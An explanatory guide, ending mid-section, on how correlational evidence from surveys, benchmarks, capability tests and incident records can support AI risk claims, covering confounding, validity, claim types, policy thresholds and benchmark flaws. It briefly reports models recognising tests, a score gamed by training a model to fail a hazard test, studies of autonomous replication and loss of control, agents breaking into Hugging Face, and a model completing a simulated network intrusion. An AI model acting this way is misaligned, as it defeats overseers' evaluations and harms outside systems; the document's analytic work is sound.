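# Using correlational AI evaluation and incident data to support risk claims

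## What correlational evidence about AI risk is

Correlational evidence is data showing that things occur or vary together, collected in a way that does not isolate what causes what. Most evidence about AI risk is correlational. Test scores record what a model did on a set of tasks. Incident reports record that something went wrong while an AI system was in use. Usage data and surveys record who uses these systems and how users differ from non-users. Developers, regulators and researchers use such data to support risk claims, which state that a harm has happened, can happen, happens at some rate, is changing, or has a particular cause. The same data can support one of these claims well and another hardly at all.

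In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed a spring 2025 survey of 20,847 people, who reported how often they used AI and how often they had felt each of nine symptoms of depression. About one in ten used AI daily. Of these daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25.9% of the others. An association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and place of residence. They write that their data fit equally well with AI use making people depressed and with depressed people turning to AI more, and that it is also possible that neither is true.

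### Correlational and causal claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that proposes standards for experiments on how AI affects people, distinguishes three types of claim in its glossary. A descriptive claim states what occurred in a particular sample under particular conditions. A correlational claim states that AI use and some outcome are statistically associated, without implying that the AI caused the outcome. A causal claim states that access to AI, or use of it, changed a specified outcome for a specified population. Causal claims need a study design that can support them, which in this paper means randomisation.

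Under this glossary's definitions, benchmark scores support descriptive claims at most, because they do not measure human outcomes. The broader term "correlational evidence" still includes them, because nobody randomised anything to produce them and people soon compare them with release dates, computing power or reports of harm to look for patterns.

Randomisation deals with a specific difficulty. Write Y(1) for how a person would fare with an AI system and Y(0) for how the same person would fare without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which no one can observe, because each person lives through only one of the two. Researchers therefore compare groups, and when people choose for themselves whether to use the system, the comparison mixes two quantities:

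average outcome of users − average outcome of non-users = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among users + (average Y(0) among users − average Y(0) among non-users)

The last bracket is the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had used the system. If lonely people seek out companion chatbots, this gap is large, but the chatbots don't cause it. When a coin toss decides who gets the system, the two groups are alike on average in everything that came before, including traits nobody measured. The bracket then averages zero, and any difference too large to be explained by chance is caused by the assignment.

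*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) applied this design to the worry about loneliness, comparing a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a trial with the same comparison found no overall effect on social health, loneliness or human relationships. Within the chatbot group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. That second finding is correlational even though it comes from a randomised trial, because randomisation determined who got the chatbot but not how humanlike they found it.

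A comparison group matters just as much for dangerous capabilities. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do that access to an AI system causes. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led from Amazon, had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with ordinary internet search. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. On one measure the model's instructions reached expert level across the domains, yet the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. Someone who saw only the quality of the model's output would have expected uplift everywhere. (The graded outcome was a written plan, so even this result is some way from a real attack.)

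### Where the data come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Academic groups built many of the best-known ones to track scientific progress. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes how scores that once served to compare methods now serve as measures of a model's usefulness in the world, often without evidence that they are valid for that purpose. This matters more now that the EU's AI Act uses benchmark performance in classifying the risk of general-purpose models.

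Capability evaluations test whether a model can do a specified task, often a dangerous one, when given tools and prompts chosen to maximise its performance. Developers, government institutes and contractors run them, usually to decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Many are red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to get a system to behave harmfully. Gupta and colleagues say red-teaming can provide existence proofs, since one success shows that a behaviour is possible. Red-teaming alone cannot show how much a population of ordinary users would gain from the model.

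An incident record describes an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Journalists, affected people, companies and officials supply the accounts, and incident databases compile them so that others can learn from the failures. An event enters a database only if somebody notices and reports it.

Usage logs are the records companies keep of conversations, sessions and agent runs, mainly to operate and improve their products. They contain detail that no outside researcher can match, but they are proprietary. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cover only active users and have no population denominator, so a reader cannot tell how users compare with non-users.

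Developers' disclosures, such as the reports that accompany a new model, contain selected results from the other sources. Some are voluntary, but New York and California have passed laws, the RAISE Act and SB 53, that require public reporting of safety evaluations. The reports can lack detail. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies. One complained that developers' summaries often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of developers' reports in which none met all the reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests.

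### How an association can mislead

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences two things and makes them correlate. In a hypothetical town, for example, 1,000 people have a history of depression and 9,000 do not. Among those with a history, 30% use a chatbot daily and 60% are currently depressed. Among the rest, both figures are 10%. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be depressed, so the chatbot has no effect. Across the whole town, however, 22.5% of daily users are depressed (270 of 1,200), compared with 14.0% of everyone else (1,230 of 8,800).

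If researchers knew each person's history, they could compare people with similar histories, and the gap would vanish. Statistical adjustment can do this only for the factors they measured. Perlis and colleagues checked social media use and found it unrelated to AI use in their sample, but they had no data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which they say might explain some of the association. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, add genetics, personality, stress and social support as possible factors, but few surveys measure all of these.

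Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect is actually the cause. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worsening mental health. A survey taken on a single date would have shown that the same young people were depressed and dependent, but not which came first. Following people over time helps establish the order, but it does not remove confounding. For example, a family crisis could cause depression first and heavy chatbot use a few months later.

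Selection bias arises when the cases in the data differ systematically from those left out. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects through platform data to studying smoking only among people who buy cigarettes. The bias can make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is. If a company surveys current users of a companion app, it misses everyone who quit because the app made them feel worse, so the app looks safer. If researchers recruit from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, the app looks more dangerous. Even a log of millions of conversations can be biased, because its size doesn't make up for the people it leaves out.

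Measurement error is the gap between what a study records and what it means to record. People misjudge their own digital habits, so self-reported AI use is partly noise. Purely random noise in the measure of use pulls a simple association towards zero. The slope that researchers find equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the measure's variance that is real, so if half of the variance is noise, they find half the true slope. Error that depends on the outcome is worse, because researchers have no formula for predicting in which direction it pushes the result. For example, depressed people might remember their screen time differently from others.

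A precise measure can also be too broad. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found almost no association between overall frequency of AI use and depressive symptoms after adjustment (a coefficient of −0.016). When use was separated by purpose, searching for information was associated with fewer symptoms (−0.089), while writing assistance (0.060) and companionship (0.039) were associated with more. These associations are all weak and open to the objections above, but they show how opposite associations can nearly cancel out when different activities are combined into "frequency of AI use".

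### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adopts four kinds of validity from a standard scheme in the social sciences. It applies them to trials, but they also work as a checklist for weaker designs.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate it with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They argue that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, but does not establish a general capacity for graduate-level reasoning. Establishing that would require testing the model on open-ended problems and in other fields.

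Internal validity is the degree to which a study can attribute a difference to the AI system rather than to something else. Confounding, selection and reverse causation all weaken it, and low internal validity is the main weakness of correlational evidence for causal claims. How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim that a particular model completed a particular intrusion in a test is not about a cause in the population, so supporting it mainly requires an honest account of the test.

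External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, systems, tasks or settings. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had studied AI in legal work using law students as participants, because practising lawyers cost too much. The study's external validity depends in part on whether lawyers would have gained as much as the students did. External validity also covers whether a finding about last year's model applies to this year's.

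Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are sufficient to support the conclusion. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment in which RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). An experiment with 15 teams could easily miss a sizeable effect, so the result is weak evidence that the models available in summer 2023 gave no help. Larger trials can also miss effects. A trial with 30 people in each arm has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations) at the usual 5% significance threshold, and only about a one-in-ten chance at the 0.5% threshold that the trial guidelines recommend for novel causal claims.

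Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for a gap in another. If a trial is flawless except for a badly chosen outcome measure, its result is reliable but does not answer the question the trial was meant to address.

### Why causal designs are scarce

Researchers cannot ethically run the most direct randomised trials of AI risk, which would assign people at random to suffer a cyberattack or a psychotic episode. They can randomly assign access to an AI system and measure something milder, such as the quality of a plan or a score on a symptom scale, but they then have to argue from that outcome to the harm. They also cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, whose motives and constraints are different.

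Rare harms are hard to study in trials because the trials would have to be very large. If an AI system doubled the rate of a harm that affects one person in 100,000 each year, a year-long trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000. Even a trial as large as that one would most likely record no cases of the harm.

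Developers update models without notice, and one interviewee in the same study saw a model begin to refuse requests that it had earlier carried out, with the old version no longer available. Participants in a three-month study may in effect test several different systems. It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI, since a person told to work without it can open a chatbot in another window, whereas a patient in a drug trial can seldom get hold of the drug. When reviewers ask about a newer model, the team has to recruit new people rather than simply rerun the test as it would a benchmark.

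Researchers disagree about how to respond. The trial guidelines call for larger samples and stricter thresholds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial run of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that pursuing statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies and that they should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. That is a reasonable response to the cost, but it gives up estimating the size of the effect, which many risk claims depend on.

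Natural experiments require fewer resources. When a company releases a feature region by region because its servers cannot handle everyone at once, the timing has little to do with the users, so researchers can compare those who got it early with those who got it late. One interviewee thought this opportunity was badly underused. Such studies depend on companies giving outsiders access to their data.

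For now, most risk claims will rest on evidence without a causal design. The trial guidelines offer little help with such evidence because their 33 recommendations apply only to randomised trials. The authors deliberately exclude observational studies, purely benchmark-based evaluations and natural experiments. Salaudeen and colleagues offer partial guidance with a three-step check, in which the reader identifies exactly what a claim is about, states the claim and reviews the evidence for it. They intend the check for risk claims too, but their worked examples concern capabilities.

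## Deciding what kind of claim is being made

Someone who writes that AI "poses a growing risk of fraud" may mean that such fraud has occurred, that it is common, that it is becoming more common, or that AI is the reason for it. Each meaning needs different evidence, so the writer has to choose one first. The trial guidelines divide claims into descriptive, correlational and causal. This is a start, but it puts a single confirmed accident in the same class as a national accident rate, which takes far more work to establish. For risk work, it is more useful to distinguish five kinds of claim.

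| Kind of claim | What it states | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A harm has happened, or a model can do something | One authenticated case |
| Level | How often it happens | A count of cases, the number of opportunities for one to occur, and a sample that represents them |
| Trend or comparison | It happens more often than before, or more often with one system than with another | Two levels, measured in the same way |
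| Prediction | A score or trait forecasts an outcome | An association that holds up in new cases, under conditions that stay the same |
| Cause | AI access or a design choice produces the harm, or a measure would reduce it | A causal design, or good reasons to reject each serious rival explanation |

Only a causal claim is about what would happen if somebody changed something, so the other four do not need a causal design. Police can establish that burglaries rose last year without knowing why, provided they counted them the same way in both years.

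### Existence, and what a failure shows

One authenticated case proves an existence claim, and further cases add nothing to it. The main task is to authenticate that case by confirming that the event took place and that the AI system did it, rather than a person using the system's account. One report with complete logs can be better evidence than a thousand doubtful reports.

For capabilities, one success shows that a model can do a task, as long as the testers did not supply the crucial step themselves. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology defends "open-world evaluations", which test agents outside benchmarks, on these grounds. It argues that they shouldn't be dismissed as publicity just because AI companies have run many of them, since the results add to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. However, one success doesn't show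 how often the model succeeds, because a company that publishes it may also have had forty failures.

A failure is much weaker evidence. It shows that one model did not succeed with particular tools and prompts in a particular number of attempts. Repeated failures put an upper limit on the model's success rate under those conditions. If the chance of success on each independent attempt is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n. After 100 failures in a row, the success rate could still be 3%, and an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes at that rate. The limit also doesn't apply to anyone with better tools than the testers had.

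This asymmetry matters when reviewers combine studies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. For one property, autonomous replication (a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself), the reviewers found one positive and one negative study, which under their rules produced an overall rating of "speculative". That rule is sensible for a claim about how models generally behave, but it seems too strict for a claim about what some model can do, because one valid success would be enough however many other tests failed. Support for the second kind of claim depends on whether the positive study really demonstrated replication, and the reviewers had doubts about that too.

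They also point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because doing so would be irresponsible. In those cases, the lack of a convincing demonstration partly reflects what researchers are willing to try.

### Prediction and intervention

A confounded correlation can support a prediction. In the hypothetical town described earlier, daily chatbot users were more often depressed only because more of them had a history of depression. A clinic in that town could reasonably screen daily users first. It would find more cases per appointment without needing to know why depression was more common among them.

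The clinic would go wrong if it tried to treat depression by taking chatbots away. Statisticians separate the two questions with the notation "do", which marks that somebody imposes a condition on everyone instead of observing who chooses it:

P(depressed | daily use) = 22.5%

P(depressed | do(daily use)) = (0.10 × 60%) + (0.90 × 10%) = 15%

The second line averages over the whole town, where 10% of people have a history of depression. The answer is also 15% if the town bans chatbots, so neither measure changes anyone's health.

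The prediction can also stop working. Suppose local employers give everyone a chatbot and the whole town starts using one daily. The depression rate among daily users falls from 22.5% to 15%, and daily use no longer helps the clinic choose whom to screen, because the confounding that made it predictive is gone. Similarly, a hazard test score may have predicted dangerous abilities well across earlier models, but it no longer does so for a model that its developer has trained to fail the test.

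Anyone who relies on a prediction has to test it on cases that weren't used to find it, and test it again whenever users, models or incentives change. The prediction is most likely to fail when people start to act on it, because that creates a reason to change the score.

### Average causes and single events

A causal claim usually concerns an average effect across many people or uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for such claims, which covers the population and task, the kind of AI access assigned, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the comparison condition and the study period. A claim that doesn't fit the template typically overreaches. A claim based on incident reports usually lacks the size of the change and the comparison, so whoever makes it has to argue against rival explanations one at a time.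 Bradford Hill's viewpoints, a checklist from epidemiology, are a common guide for doing this.

Investigators often establish the cause of a single event without a comparison group. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle, driving itself with a human operator on board, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking towards her phone. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

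A finding like this depends on a detailed record of the sequence of events and a well-understood mechanism that connects them. People know what happens when a car travels at 39 mph towards someone the driver hasn't seen. They can say with some confidence that an attentive driver would have acted sooner, which is a causal claim because it describes what would have happened otherwise.

A claim that automation contributed to a particular crash is different from a claim about its average effect on crashes. In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free partial automation system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered just before impact, according to Collision Repair Mag. The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, and it found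 that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. BlueCruise might still prevent more crashes than it contributes to, just as seat belts save lives on average even if one traps a driver in a burning car and contributes to that death. Finding out would require crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads with and without the system.

Investigators can do this work only if someone kept records. The NTSB's (2026) report on the two BlueCruise crashes listed two safety issues of this kind, the lack of federal requirements for data recording and manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes involving their partly automated vehicles. AI agents often leave fuller records than cars do. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) describes how investigators used roughly 1,300 transcripts to work out why OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. Harm to a chatbot's user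 is harder to explain, even when the log shows every message, because nobody understands how conversations change people's decisions as well as engineers understand braking. The log of a conversation that preceded a suicide may show that the chatbot encouraged it without showing what the person would have done otherwise.

### One sentence rewritten five ways

Consider the sentence "AI voice cloning is causing an explosion of fraud." It contains a trend and a cause, and "explosion" hints at a high level as well. An analyst at an imaginary bank could replace it with any of these claims, in which every figure is invented:

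- Existence: "In May a caller used a cloned voice to persuade a customer to transfer £9,000, and the call recording and payment record confirm it."
- Level: "In a random sample of 2,000 fraud reports from 2025, 100 involved a cloned voice."
- Trend: "In a random sample of 2,000 reports from 2024, the same checks found 60."
- Prediction: "Customers in the top tenth of our risk score reported four times as many cloned-voice frauds over the next year as other customers."
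- Cause: "We randomly assigned customers to a 24-hour hold on transfers to new recipients, and those with the hold lost 30% less to fraud over six months."

All five claims are narrower than the original. The level claim covers only fraud that customers reported. The trend claim is about the share of reports involving cloned voices, which rose from 3% to 5%, but total fraud may not have risen if criminals just switched methods. The causal claim is about the hold because the bank can randomise that, but not criminals' access to voice cloning. To support the original sentence, the analyst would have to compare total fraud with what it would have been without voice cloning, when some of the same criminals would have used their own voices.

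A claim of the right kind can still be too broad. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the claim that a model with a high GPQA score can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This claim falls between the narrow and sweeping ones described earlier, and they judge that it, too, needs more evidence than the benchmark provides.

### How much evidence is enough to act

Even when a claim is worded well, policymakers must still decide whether the evidence justifies acting. They can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting without enough of it has its own risks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this an "evidence dilemma", as One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains.

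*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. The paper was written during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models that the governor later vetoed. It calls for researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It also proposes a blueprint that sets out in advance which policy should follow if a particular capability or harm appears. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-enabled cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if certain warning signs emerged.

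Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, so a policy that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some effects are easier to measure than others, and unprecedented failures leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth killed its crew. The paper also describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

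Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They respond to the objection that these measures would lead to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers it was needed.

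The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and reporting of harms after release, and they apply their high standard only to highly committal policy, a term they never define. The two groups still disagree mostly about whether governments should compel developers to produce evidence now. Bommasani and colleagues think researchers must first study how much disclosure is worth the burden. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, at least for measures that impose little burden, because outsiders can't easily study the value of information that companies haven't disclosed.

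The argument from bias is less decisive, because evidence can also be biased towards alarm. Uuk and colleagues warn that their sample probably contains too many striking positive results, since null results attract less attention. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, largely agrees with Casper and colleagues but mentions a cynical theory that AI companies overstate the dangers so that regulators will depend on them for guidance. Hiscott also repeats the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is true where nobody has looked. But if a monitoring programme would have caught a harm nine times out of ten and found nothing, that is good evidence that the harm did not occur.

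Later writers disagree about what should count as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside observed harms. A 2026 forum post, *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, is stricter and objects to forecasts of imminent human-level AI that rest on narratives and improvised models.

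An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence defends strict norms of evidence, even though its author is worried about catastrophic risk. The author argues that looser norms would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI safety laws. But science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, 94 years before the UN climate panel's first report. AI also changes faster than researchers can run trials. In a randomised trial, the research organisation METR found that early 2025 AI tools seemed to slow software developers down slightly. When METR tried to study late 2025 tools, developers dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI.

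### Setting the threshold

One way to resolve the dispute is to let the standard of proof vary from case to case. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors justify the evidence they require based on the claim, the severity, distribution and reversibility of errors, and the available alternatives. Where several explanations remain credible, assessors should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. This test is useful for correlational evidence. In the US survey described earlier, daily AI users were more often depressed than other people. Offering them screening could make sense whether AI use leads to depression or the reverse, but restricting their access makes sense only if AI use causes the depression.

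A simple calculation shows how the threshold depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that a risk claim is true, A the cost of acting if it is false, and M the cost of failing to act if it is true. The expected cost of acting needlessly is (1 − p)A, and the expected cost of missing the harm is pM. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)A, which means when

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a regulator is considering two responses to voice-cloning fraud. If the risk claim were false, a compulsory hold on transfers to new recipients would waste £10 million, and a rule requiring banks to report cases would waste £1 million. Both figures are invented.

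| Cost of a missed harm (M) | Probability needed for the hold (A = £10m) | Probability needed for the reporting rule (A = £1m) |
|---|---|---|
| £10m | 50% | 9% |
| £40m | 20% | 2.4% |
| £90m | 10% | 1.1% |
| £990m | 1% | 0.1% |

The table supports part of the case for process regulation, since the cheaper measure needs far less evidence. But the last column assumes that reporting would prevent as much harm as the hold, which is generous. If reporting prevented only a tenth of a £90 million loss, M would be £9 million and the required probability would rise to 10%, the same as for the hold, even though reporting costs less.

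The claim behind p also has to match the action. To justify the hold, the regulator needs a probability that it would reduce losses, which is a causal claim. Proof that one criminal has cloned one voice doesn't establish that probability. The reporting rule can be justified with much less evidence, because it is partly meant to find out how common the fraud is.

Correlational evidence rarely yields a precise p. Uuk and colleagues consider exact probabilities hard to justify in their field, so they grade the quality and direction of the evidence instead. Their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" for loss of control therefore does not mean "unlikely", and they treat weak evidence as a reason to look for more evidence. The formula still helps when p is imprecise. If the threshold is 1%, a regulator only has to decide whether the evidence puts the probability clearly above or below that. People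 who disagree about whether it is 5% or 40% can support the same measure.

If M is large enough, however, the formula justifies action on almost any scenario. A harm that would cost £10 trillion justifies the £10 million measure even if its probability is only one in a million, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk using benchmark scores and incident reports. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that societies would run out of money if they acted on every imaginable catastrophe. For extreme harms, the quality of the evidence therefore has to count separately from the size of the loss.

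Setting an acceptable failure rate is also a political judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public, through regulators, must make this judgement for high-risk AI, and that engineers cannot make it for them. No major jurisdiction has yet set such a rate. Aviation's standard of one in a billion came out of a long process of expert consensus. Gathering evidence also costs money, and EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate to their aims. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that work on evidence-based policy has not settled how much testing a regulator can legally require of a developer.

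## Collecting and checking benchmark and capability results

After settling the claim and the standard of proof, an analyst checks the test results one at a time. A score depends on the model, the tasks, the software around the model, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. Changing just one of these can move the score by tens of percentage points. The analyst should therefore go back to the tester's own report and note the exact version of the model, the date, the budget for each attempt, whether any safeguards were on, and who could block publication.

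| Check | What to find out | Usual effect on a capability score if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | Which tasks, under which conditions? | The score is about something other than the claim |
| Items | Can a right answer fail, or a wrong one pass? | Too low or too high |
| Training exposure | Had the model seen the questions or answers? | Too high |
| Effort | How large a budget did the testers allow? | Too low |
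| Tools and software | What could the model use and remember? | Too low |
| Scoring | What counted as success, and what happened to cheating? | Too low or too high |
| Evaluation awareness | Did the model recognise the test? | Often too low, and bad behaviour looks too rare |
| Number of runs | How many runs, on how many different tasks? | Uncertain in both directions |

### What the test measures

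The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a long cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack.

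AISI concludes from that result that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, which is a narrower claim than "AI can hack companies". AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended networks. For the test, AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, included no active defenders, and set no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm.

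Failures need the same care. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The version of Mythos Preview in the April report got stuck in the network's ordinary IT parts and did not complete it, so the result is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems.

Safety benchmarks often cover less than their names suggest. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. A model could pass all of these and still fail in a way nobody had thought of.

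### Whether the items are sound

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and edits the code, and hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests require details that are missing from the description. One imports a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

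The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model kept failing them. Such problems are the most likely to have bad tests. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. If nobody could solve any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Bad tests could therefore account for most of the gap between the best models' scores and 100%. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers, because models tend to pass those problems.

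OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken problems, and a separate group of software engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass.

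The flaws push scores both up and down, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct a score. If 30% of the problems are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken problems amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, which is a reason to want independent audits as well.

### Whether the model had seen the answers

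Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers. OpenAI checked for it by using GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about every problem in SWE-bench Verified. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it identified from memory the later version of the software that had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't mention.

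This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it does not show how many points the exposure added. Testers can estimate that by writing new problems of the same kind and difficulty and measuring how far the score drops. They can also keep the questions secret from the start. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in July 2026 to test models on data their developers cannot access.

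Contamination makes a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones, look more advanced than they are. On a benchmark of harmful requests, it makes the model look safer than it is, because a model trained to refuse those exact requests can still answer slightly different ones.

### Effort, tools and software

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in testing. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on each of its shorter cyber tasks. AISI did this to keep results comparable over time, and says that the limit understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed it. On The Last Ones, where AISI allowed 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview was still improving when it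 reached the limit.

A score under a tight token limit works well for comparing models, but it is poor evidence that a model can't do something, because an attacker with enough money can pay for more tokens.

The software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, known as a harness or scaffold, can affect scores more than the model's own settings do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, gives two main scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning setting was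 "none".

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

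ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same interface. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products, which also raise its scores. Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they support different claims. Comparing models requires a common harness, while showing what a skilled person could do with Astra requires the harness that person would choose.

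Comparing scores from different harnesses produces a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

### How testers score success

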